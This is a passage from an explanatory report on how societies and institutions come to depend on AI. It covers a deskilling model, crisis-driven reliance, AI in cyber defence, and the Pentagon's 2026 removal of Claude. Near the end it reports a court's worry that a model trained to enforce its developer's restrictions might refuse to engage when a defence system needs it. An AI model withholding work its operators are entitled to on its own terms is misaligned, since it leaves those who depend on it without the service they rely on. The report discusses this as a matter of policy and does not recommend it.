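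Park, Kim and Han (2026) report in *The enrichment paradox* that 38 to 44% of pilots in a group of 16, or six or seven people, failed basic awareness tasks. Treating these failures as lost skill assumes that nearly all the pilots could once have passed, which is plausible for trained pilots but was not measured. Park and colleagues attribute the difference between manual and mental skills to practice. Pilots still fly by hand for 5 to 15 minutes per flight, while automation has almost completely taken over the mental work.

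Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded in 2016 that automation does erode the fine motor skills pilots need for hand-flying. The evidence on pilots is therefore stronger for a general link between practice and skill than for a rule about which skills last without practice.

### The Park, Kim and Han model

Park and colleagues, three electrical engineers in South Korea, used results like these to build a mathematical model of how a society might lose its skills. It has two main quantities, both between 0 and 1. H is human capability, with 1 meaning full competence, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. The first equation gives the speed at which capability changes:

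dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part of the equation represents learning. People learn at a basic rate α, and the H in this term makes them learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets people who have lost all their skill start learning again. The factor (1 − H) slows learning as people approach full competence, and (1 − D) limits learning to the work they still do themselves. The second part represents forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with both the skill people have and the share of work they delegate. With the paper's usual values of 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β, people at half of full capability stay at that level if they delegate about 46% of their work, and lose skill if they delegate more.

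The second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, at a speed set by γ. They also copy each other, with a strength set by δ, so delegation can rise even when AI is somewhat worse than they are. The D(1 − D) factors make delegation spread slowly when D is near 0 or 1 and fastest in between. Like the buyers in Arthur's model of competing technologies, people compare only what is available now, and nobody practises to keep a fallback.

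The model has two stable states. In one, people have full capability and delegate nothing, and they return to this state after a small disturbance as long as K is below 1. In the other, they have no capability and delegate everything. A tipping point lies between the two, and a society's final state depends on which side it starts on.

Park and colleagues claim that the dependent state is practically irreversible. They estimate that recovery takes about 1/(αε) time units, which is 2,000 at their usual learning rate (α = 0.05) when ε is 0.01. They conclude that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

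Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With no delegation, D is 0 and the forgetting term disappears. Getting from H = 0 to H = 0.5 then takes

ln[(0.5 + ε) / 0.5ε] / [α(1 + ε)]

which is about 4.6/α, or 92 time units. The figure of 100/α assumes that people keep learning at the very slow speed at which they begin, but in the model they speed up as they learn. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which matches the equation for people who start at H = 0.01. Losing that much capability takes longer. At full delegation, the fall from 0.5 to 0.01 takes 130 units.

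The units also have no fixed length in years. Ninety-two units is less than two years if one unit is a week, and nearly eight years if it is a month. Either could be too slow for a hospital whose software has just failed, but neither amounts to centuries.

People in the model are trapped because they keep delegating. As long as AI is available and better than they are, they delegate more and get no practice. With the paper's usual values, γ and δ are equal, so delegation falls only if H is greater than K + D. If K is 0.85, this can't happen once people delegate more than 15% of their work, however good they are. To get out, they would have to stop using AI and accept worse results while they relearned. Lost skill therefore adds to the difficulty of leaving, which can be great enough to keep people dependent even when they are able to learn.

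### The threshold and the benefits of practice

The paper's best-known claim, that human capability collapses when K passes about 0.85, comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps. The simulated people's capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, at 0.594 when K was 0.85, and at 0.162 when K was 0.90. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which giving prey more food can destabilise the system.

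The threshold depends heavily on where people start. In the simulations, they began at about H = 0.8 and delegated 10% of their work. When K is 0.85, the tipping point in the equations is at about H = 0.94 and D = 0.09, so they started on the side where people lose capability. In the paper's supplement, people who start at H = 0.95 and delegate only 2% keep nearly all their capability at every K below 1. The 0.85 threshold therefore applies to people with the starting point used in the simulations and is not a general limit on how capable AI can safely become.

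The published equations do not fully reproduce the threshold either. When started from the same point as the simulations but without their random variation, the equations lead to collapse even when K is 0.78. The simulations also had a setting for "scope", the share of tasks that AI can do, which appears in neither equation and may explain the difference. Park and colleagues do describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from the model, and say that long-term studies still have to test it.

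The paper also claims that periodic AI failures are good for people's skills. In its model, when K was 0.9, people with perfectly reliable AI ended at a capability of 0.127, and people whose AI was unavailable 25% of the time ended at 0.346, about 2.7 times as high. The direction makes sense because people get practice when they have to work without AI. The size of the effect is less certain, because for failures 5% of the time, the main paper gives a final capability of 0.16 and the supplement gives about 0.35. The model also includes only the practice people gain from failures, not the harm that failures might cause to patients or passengers.

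Compulsory practice has a similar effect without the surprise. When K was 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of their work without AI raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, meaning 92% more than people would have kept without the requirement. The people had started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60% of their skill. Only the strictest rule in the paper, 40% practice, kept them above 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as the minimum for resilience.

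Delegating some work might also free people to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version of the model. When people put all the time saved on one skill into the other, they became slightly more capable overall, until AI became good at both. This benefit doesn't help much if the AI fails, because a doctor who has become better at talking to patients would still have to find adenomas without it.

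### How well does the evidence support the model?

The model's forgetting rates come from the studies of doctors, students and pilots, plus one of people who navigate by GPS. Park and colleagues calculated each rate from a single reported decline, so the curve had to fit, and they acknowledge that this doesn't test the model. They also treat students who learned less as if they had forgotten something. The paper says the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but that figure compares a rate per month for pilots with a rate per session for students.

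A more ambitious test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They report that it accounted for about 95% of the variation with only three parameters. However, the equation also needs a starting level for each country, and large, lasting differences between countries probably explain much of the fit.

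The bigger problem is the measure of delegation, which was the share of people with internet access. That share reached 97% in Sweden. As a value of D, this would mean that Swedish students did only 3% of their mathematics themselves. Internet access also correlates with national wealth and many other things that affect schools. The average score across OECD countries fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018, and by another 17 between 2018 and 2022, a period that included the pandemic. Deskilling could explain the finding that scores fell more where more people were online, but so could many other things.

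Park and colleagues could not have confirmed the threshold with this fit in any case, because they took the level of delegation from the internet data instead of using the second equation, in which people delegate more as their skills decline. Without that equation, the model has no tipping point.

Their measurement of K is also weak. They divided AI models' scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, by human scores, capped each ratio at 1 and took the average. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. GPT-4 had already reached the maximum on the medical test in 2023, so later models could not score higher on it. The average is therefore a poor measure of differences in ability near the top of the scale. The medical exam also tests only a small part of a doctor's work.

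If GPT-4's score on the American bar exam was as low as a later analysis estimated, its average falls from 0.86 to 0.83, which is below the threshold. Park and colleagues accept that test scores may overstate how well AI does real work, and say that their values of K are upper limits.

### When an institution loses a skill

An institution can lose an ability even if none of its staff get worse at their jobs. Suppose a hospital has ten doctors who can do colonoscopies without AI, two of whom train the others. If those two retire and nobody replaces them, the other eight may still be excellent, but the hospital can no longer teach newcomers. The same can happen if the hospital stops updating its written procedures, or if young doctors see no point in learning a method they never expect to use.

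The studies of doctors and pilots tested people who were already trained, so they reveal little about people who train with AI from the start. Even the least experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and none had learned the job with AI from the start. The experiment with Turkish students is more relevant because it suggests that people who train with AI may learn less than their predecessors did, but a few mathematics lessons are very different from training for a profession. In another letter about the Polish study, printed alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, two Israeli doctors warned that trainees who wait for the software's markings might never learn to search properly. That is a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet followed trainees for long enough to find out.

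Park and colleagues include institutions in their model, but only by assumption. They use a higher value of ε for an individual who still remembers something and a lower one for an institution that has lost its knowledge. With no delegation, recovery then takes 28 time units for the individual and 77.8 for the institution. In some simulations, new people also replace 2% of the population at each step and arrive with the average skill of those already there, so newcomers are less skilled if the average falls. Dependence still develops, but more slowly, when newcomers instead arrive with a fixed capability of 0.5.

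Real institutions can do better than this by bringing in skills from outside, if those skills are available. A hospital that has lost its own trainers could hire one from another hospital or send its doctors there to learn. As with translators, this gets harder if other employers have let their skilled people go too. The number of skilled people left in a whole profession may therefore matter more than the number any one employer has kept.

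## Why can a crisis make deeper reliance look like the only rational choice?

The people who keep a fallback working are often the ones an organisation most needs elsewhere in an emergency. Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls by urgency. It also keeps a small control room of dispatchers who practise ranking calls themselves every month. Then a heatwave doubles the number of calls.

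The service now has only hours to act, so it can't make changes that take months. Software that saves two minutes per call is convenient in an ordinary week, but in a heatwave it affects how many people get an ambulance in time. Managers let the system choose the hospital as well, and they skip the usual trial because the heatwave would end first. They cancel the practice sessions and move the control-room dispatchers to answering phones. Each step makes sense, but each makes the service more reliant on the system. The dispatchers also get no practice at dispatching during the emergency, because the AI is still running. In Park and colleagues' model, the benefit of periodic AI failures arises only when the AI itself stops.

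American regulators similarly loosened their checks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020 the Food and Drug Administration let companies sell antibody tests without first getting its authorisation. Many of the tests were inaccurate, and on 4 May the agency told makers to apply for authorisation. Two of its senior officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later wrote that the March policy had been flawed. The agency could correct it within seven weeks because laboratories could check the tests and nobody yet depended on them.

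### Staying, leaving overnight and leaving over a year

Suppose an ambulance service expects its AI system to cause 50 units of harm over the next five years by ranking some urgent calls too low. Dropping the system overnight would cause 100, because the control room could not handle all the calls. Keeping it is clearly better, so a manager who considers only these two options can honestly say that there is no alternative.

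The service could also take a year to leave, keeping the system running while it trains more dispatchers. That costs 30, plus whatever harm the system does in the meantime, so it beats both other options if that harm is below 20. If the harm is spread evenly over the five years, one year of it comes to 10, and leaving costs 40. If half the harm came in the first year, leaving would cost 55, and staying would be better at 50.

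Now suppose that the harm is even, and that the service takes people from the control room in response to a heatwave, then a flu epidemic, then a flood. Each move prevents 3 units of harm but adds 10 units to the harm caused by leaving over a year, because fewer experienced dispatchers remain to train new ones. The three moves raise that harm from 30 to 60. Counting the harm the system does during the changeover as well, leaving is no better than staying after the heatwave and clearly worse after the epidemic. After the flood, leaving would be worse even if the system did no harm during the changeover.

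The ambulance service had an alternative before the heatwave, but the emergencies have since eliminated it, although nobody decided to give it up. The managers can defend each decision, since people needed ambulances and the service had no plans to leave. At the Post Office, by contrast, short deadlines only made a slow alternative look unavailable.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The managers treated the 50 units of harm as known, but they could still learn more about it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a similar problem, whether to develop wild land. Nobody can undo the development, and people may find out later how much the land was worth to them. Anyone who considers this chance to learn will value preserving the land more highly than someone who ignores it.

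Economists call the difference quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is hard to reverse and waiting will bring new information. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so it applies even to someone who cares only about the average result.

Suppose the 50 units are an average of two equally likely possibilities. The AI system is either fairly good and does 20 units of harm over five years, or bad and does 80. An independent review will soon show which. After the heatwave, the change itself would add 40 units. If the system is good, the service stays and suffers 20 units. If it is bad, the service leaves and suffers 56, with 40 from the change and 16 from a year of the higher harm. The average is 38 units, compared with 50 for a service that could not leave.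 The fallback therefore reduces the average harm by 12 units, even though leaving and staying looked equally bad before the review.

After the epidemic and the flood, leaving a bad system would cause 76 units of harm, and the average rises to 48. Taking people from the control room in those two emergencies prevented 6 units of harm but caused 10. The managers left those 10 units out of their comparison because they assumed the service would never have a reason to leave.

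An emergency measure can still be worth taking after accounting for quasi-option value. Both of those measures would have been worth it if each had prevented 8 units of harm. The emergency itself can also do irreversible harm, as when a caller dies waiting for an ambulance.

A related idea applies before anyone adopts a system. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares quasi-option value with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on investment. They argue that a firm benefits from being able to postpone an irreversible investment. A crisis removes much of that benefit because the firm needs the new capacity now.

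### Do emergency measures last?

The ambulance service would have been safe if it had sent its dispatchers back to the control room after each emergency. It is uncertain whether organisations usually reverse their emergency measures, but scholars have long disputed whether governments do. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government had grown through a ratchet effect. In his account, people want the government to act in a war or a depression, and officials take on new powers. Afterwards they give some of these up, but the government stays larger than it would otherwise have been. New agencies have staff and clients who want to keep them, courts have accepted the new powers, and the public has got used to them. In 1961, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had described a similar pattern in British public spending.

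Some US history fits the thesis well. Federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, and never fell below $2.8 billion in the 1920s. In 1943 Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages, which helped pay for the war, and employers still withhold it today.

Critics reply that much of the extra spending in the 1920s went on war debts and veterans, which were delayed costs of the war, not new activities, and that prices had also risen. Government also grew a great deal in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars. Statistical tests of Peacock and Wiseman's version have produced conflicting results. Many emergency measures also end, even if they outlast the emergency. Britain, for example, introduced identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952. The ratchet is probably a real tendency, but it is hard to say how much of the growth of government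 it explains.

The pandemic offers more direct evidence about technology. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, covered about 840,000 remote medical visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, according to the US health department. Use fell after the first wave but stayed well above its pre-pandemic level. Congress kept extending the temporary rules that allowed many of these visits, even after the official emergency ended in May 2023.

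Working from home lasted too. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found that Americans did about 5% of their full working days at home before the pandemic, around 60% in the spring of 2020 and still more than a quarter in 2023. Their explanations include the equipment people had bought and the skills they had learned, which would be less useful if they went back to the office. But they found that working from home had also gone better than people expected, so many may have kept doing it because they liked it.

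Governments dropped other pandemic technology once it had little use. Britain closed its contact-tracing app in April 2023, and Germany put its own into hibernation that June. But while such systems were running, governments could expand their use. Singapore's government had said it would use its contact-tracing data only for tracing, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could use it in criminal investigations.

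A shock can also reveal an alternative that people had overlooked. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems studied a strike that closed much of the London Underground for two days in February 2014. About 5% of regular commuters kept their new route afterwards, apparently because they had never found the best one before.

The pandemic shows that technology adopted in a crisis can last, but it is little evidence that a crisis destroys the older method. Doctors went on seeing patients in person, and most offices reopened. The loss in the ambulance example came from running down the control room. Studies of adoption rarely record what happened to the fallback. Some writers on catastrophic risk go much further and describe a crisis as the trigger for a failure from which nobody can recover.

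### Do defenders need AI because attackers have it?

In 2026 the clearest argument that an emergency requires more use of AI came from computer security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company would let Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic argued that AI had sharply reduced the cost and expertise needed to find and exploit such flaws, and that these abilities would soon spread to people who would misuse them, so defenders had to find the flaws first.

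Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The software's maintainers have fixed both, which is some outside confirmation. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets people check later that it already knew the details. Outsiders could not verify the total at the time, and it came from the company that sells the model.

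Other evidence suggests that AI can help defenders. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, the finalists' AI systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic is again the source, and it is reporting on misuse of its own product. Still, there is good evidence that both attackers and defenders can use AI to find flaws.

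How much this makes defenders depend on AI varies with how they use it. A flaw that a model finds and an engineer fixes stays fixed even if the provider withdraws the model the next day. But if AI watches a network and responds to attacks within seconds, withdrawing it leaves the network exposed at once. In a statement reported by SecurityBrief, Microsoft described cybersecurity as "no longer bound by purely human capacity". An organisation that plans its defences on that basis can't expect its staff to take over all the AI's work, much like the insurers whose customers came to request more quotes than people could handle.

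The emergency may also never end. Anthropic expected that defending the world's software might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months. Each better model could expose flaws that the last one missed, so a defender that stopped after one round of searching would fall behind. A security team may therefore have to rebuild its fallback while the attacks continue, whereas the ambulance service has quiet months in which to rebuild its control room.

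The terms of access could deepen the dependence. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Free use helps maintainers with little money, but it also works like the introductory offers that Farrell and Klemperer describe. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its advanced cyber capabilities, for which security professionals must apply. This makes misuse harder, but it also means defenders need the provider's approval as well as its product.

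Quasi-option value does not clearly favour waiting here, because a hospital cannot take back patient records once thieves have published them. There is a strong case for using AI to find flaws now, but a much weaker one for giving up the fallback. Organisations can also disconnect equipment that does not need to be online, keep backups that attackers cannot reach, and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common errors. These measures reduce both the need for AI and the harm from losing it. Some take years, however, and an emergency makes it tempting to put them off.

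### Do people defend systems they cannot leave?

The independent review helps the ambulance service only if its managers are willing to read it. Some psychologists think that people who feel trapped in a system or dependent on it become less willing to find fault with it. They draw on system justification theory, the idea that people want to believe the social systems they live under are fair.

Laurin's master's thesis, *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality* (2008), tested this. In one experiment, 54 Canadians read that leaving Canada would become either easier or harder. They then read that male graduates' starting salaries were 20% higher than women's, and rated two explanations for the gap from 1 to 9. Women who had read that leaving would be harder rated "genuine differences between men and women" 5.23 on average, compared with 3.07 for the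 other women. That difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. They also blamed unfairness in Canadian society less, at 5.15 compared with 6.43, but chance could more easily explain that difference. Men's answers did not differ significantly between the two groups, which fits Laurin's idea that people explain away the unfairness that could hurt them.

Laurin tested whether women defend a country that is hard to leave because they are stuck in it or because they assume such a country must be fair. In the study, 62 Canadian women read that either Canada or Germany was becoming hard to leave, then explained a pay gap in one of the two countries. Women who read that Canada was hard to leave blamed the Canadian gap on unfairness less than women who read this about Germany (5.50 compared with 6.75). Reading that Germany was hard to leave did not make women excuse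 the German gap. This suggests that people defend a system because they are stuck in it themselves.

*Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (2010), by Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, reports three similar experiments. One found a similar effect when the system was the participants' own university. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes another, with 28 Canadian women, which appears to be the women's half of the thesis experiment. With about 14 women in each group, a few unusual answers could change the result considerably.

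In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, Shepherd and Kay proposed that people who find an issue too complicated feel more dependent on the government to deal with it, trust the government more as a result, and then avoid information that might damage that trust. In one study, 46 students read either a simple or a complicated description of a biofuel. Those who read the complicated version rated the public's dependence on the government 0.68 standard deviations higher, and their own trust in the government to manage the fuel 0.61 standard deviations higher.

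In another study, Shepherd and Kay told 163 Americans that their country had either 40 or 240 years of usable oil left. Among those who read 40, people who found energy policy more complicated were keener to avoid learning about the shortage (standardised coefficient 0.41). Among those who read 240, the link was weaker (0.12) and could have been due to chance. Urgency seemed to make people who found the issue complicated want to know less, although the difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant.

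They found something similar in a study of 197 Americans after the 2008 recession. Among the people most affected by the recession, reading a complicated account of the economy instead of a simple one reduced interest in news articles with negative or vague titles by about a third of a standard deviation. It didn't change their interest in articles with positive titles. Among the people least affected, the complicated account increased interest in the negative articles.

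The last study tested the whole chain on 58 Canadians. Those who read the complicated account ticked about 5 of 18 things they could do to get through the recession, compared with 7 for the other readers. They also scored higher on dependence (by 0.66 standard deviations), trust (0.75) and wanting to avoid economic news (0.72). Shepherd and Kay controlled only which account people read, so the study is weaker evidence that dependence causes trust, or that trust causes avoidance.

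These effects are moderate to large, but most of the samples were small and several results were barely statistically significant. Such results often fail to replicate. Later tests of related claims have mostly been discouraging. FORRT, a research group that tracks replications, reports in its entry on *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* that Japanese experiments in 2026 found no sign of the effects expected when people feel their system is under threat. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports the result in its title from a repeat of another experiment in this field, though the repeat was online and the original was in person.

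Laurin also suggested to the Association for Psychological Science that poor people, who often cannot afford to emigrate, might be the most motivated to defend a system that treats them badly. But a large 2013 study by Brandt, described in FORRT's entry on *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, tested a similar claim and found that disadvantaged people in many countries were generally no more likely than others to see their system as legitimate, and often less likely. None of these tests repeated the emigration experiments, so the effect of feeling trapped is still uncertain.

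Even if the effect is real, it is unclear whether a crisis would strengthen or weaken it. Friesen, Laurin and colleagues (2018), in their review of the theory, list threat, dependence and inescapability among the conditions that lead people to defend the way things are, and a crisis can bring all three. But *Brexit and Trump*, which compares the theory with a rival, points out that the effects should be strongest when a system seems stable as well as hard to leave, and a crisis can make a system seem unstable.

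The experiments also concern countries, governments and a university, not technology. The Post Office had legal and financial reasons to insist for years that Horizon was reliable, which would explain its behaviour without any of this psychology. The finding about information may be the most useful one for an organisation that depends on AI, because managers who avoid bad news about a system will not learn when they should leave it, and their fallback then loses much of its value.

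"Stockholm syndrome", the idea that hostages grow attached to their captors, is much weaker evidence. The name comes from a bank robbery in Stockholm in August 1973, when four employees were held hostage for six days and some seemed to side with the robbers. Namnyak and colleagues reviewed the research in 2008 and found that there was little of it, that it relied heavily on cases from the news, and that it offered no validated diagnostic criteria. One of the Stockholm hostages, Kristin Enmark, told the Swedish prime minister by telephone during the siege that she was more afraid of a police attack than of the robbers. She may simply have judged a rescue more dangerous than waiting.

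### When a crisis drives users away

Some crises lead people to depend less on a supplier. In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, the Netherlands and several other countries, and cut their total output. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. France responded by building many nuclear power stations, which raised the nuclear share of its electricity from under 10% to about 75% by 1990. Oil's share of Japan's energy fell from more than three-quarters in 1973 to less than 60% by the mid-1980s. In 1974 a group of importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, which requires members that import oil to keep stocks equal to 90 days of net imports as a fallback.

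The ambulance service uses its AI system more during a heatwave because the system becomes more useful, whereas an embargo makes buyers look for another supplier because their current one has become less reliable. The cyber argument resembles the heatwave case as long as defenders can count on their AI providers. If a large provider suddenly cut them off, they would have a strong reason to diversify.

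A shock from the supplier does not always make a buyer diversify. The United States was a target of the 1973 oil embargo, yet imports rose from about 35% of the oil it used that year to about 47% in 1977, partly because price controls kept petrol cheaper and gave drivers less reason to cut back. Countries that did diversify did so slowly. France needed more than a decade to build its reactors, and high oil prices for much of that time helped to justify the expense.

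Leaving one supplier can also create a new dependence. France had built many of its reactors to similar designs, which saved money but meant they could share faults. In 2022, corrosion in the pipes of some reactors forced a series of shutdowns and helped bring French nuclear output to its lowest level since 1988. That year, France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in more than four decades.

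## What happened when people and institutions had to give up an AI system?

It is hard to check how much people need an AI system until someone takes it away. Between 2023 and 2026, governments and companies withdrew several widely used systems, some permanently and some for a few weeks. Other AI systems stayed available each time, so these cases mostly test dependence on one provider or model rather than on AI in general.

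### The Pentagon and Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions on military use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out.

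Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* described Claude as the only AI model then used in the military's classified systems. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had become the second company to win approval for classified settings that same week. But Axios's sources doubted that xAI's model, Grok, could replace Claude like for like. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of the ban. The Pentagon therefore had alternatives, but none of them was ready to take over.

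Claude was mainly used to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them, a source told CBS News for *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also worked inside Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that organises intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. Officials used the two together for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, compared this use to a chatbot. Claude ran on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon.

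Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from defence contracts. According to Anthropic's complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* (2026), the Pentagon sent its letter, dated 3 March, on the evening of 4 March. Some reports date the designation differently. The BBC gives February because Hegseth announced the decision on 27 February, while CBS News and Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (2026) use 5 March, when the Pentagon made a public statement.

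### How hard was Claude to replace?

Before the break, one official told Axios that separating the military from Claude would be an "enormous pain", and another said that competing models were "just behind" in specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*). But a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to replace one model with another. They may have been describing different parts of the job. Installing the new model is quick, but staff also have to rebuild what they attached to the old one and get the result through security review. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

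Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Military Times, March 2026). Maven contained prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Other developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. A contractor thought recertifying the systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system takes 12 to 18 months.

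Staff also had to change their habits. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. More errors could therefore go unnoticed for a time, even if the new model was just as accurate on average.

Some users delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors were considering whether to move quickly to another provider or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. The length of the phase-out is a poor measure of its difficulty, because some of the people responsible for it were waiting for the order to be dropped.

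On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. She would consider exemptions only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", and only with a plan to reduce the risk. As with Baldwin's oil importers, this standard leaves open how costly an alternative can be and still be viable. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests", according to Financial Express.

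In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving wartime operations in Iran from Claude to other products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's products by 10 September, and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

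That was 220 days after the ban and more than five weeks past the six-month deadline. The BBC's sources said Claude was still widely used the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described its use through Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the change as a success, while some of the BBC's sources were former officials who may have known more about the earlier months. The total time the change took is more certain than the order in which the parts moved.

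Even so, the Pentagon replaced Claude in well under the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had suggested, and far faster than the Post Office is replacing Horizon. The change was easier because rival companies wanted the work and other language models could do many of Claude's tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also repeatedly offered to help with the removal, and the Pentagon kept using Claude throughout the phase-out. If Anthropic had cut off access on 27 February, the military would have gone to war the next day without a tested substitute.

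### What did the military lose?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much money and time the change took or how many mistakes it caused. In March an official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's work, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. This is one of the few signs of how the Pentagon would manage without AI, and it suggests that staff could still do some tasks in an older way, though more slowly.

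Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, using AI for work that used to take days of analysis. Analysts working by hand would probably have had to consider far fewer targets.

Opinions of the replacements differ. In March a contractor called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. The models had changed by then, but Michael was also defending his department's decision.

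Another official told Vincent that a person could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer as in four hours on government systems. The official was criticising GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which did not let staff build agents or use AI inside their email. The difference comes mostly from the platform's limits, so it is weak evidence about the effect of replacing Claude.

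Defence contractors reported less difficulty. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single provider of language models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). An investor said that ten of his firm's start-ups had backed off using Claude for defence work within days and were looking for replacements (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). Lockheed Martin's statement is a forecast, and the start-ups had strong reasons to show that they were complying, but both accounts fit the idea that a customer with several suppliers can leave one without much difficulty.

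Michael also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model, even apart from its dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes so often. He said the military now uses several. The military had found giving up Claude hard but manageable, even in wartime, so its dependence was serious but not hostage-like.

### The court cases

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the wider ban on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, so her ruling did not oblige it to keep Claude.

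The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through Claude's training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage.

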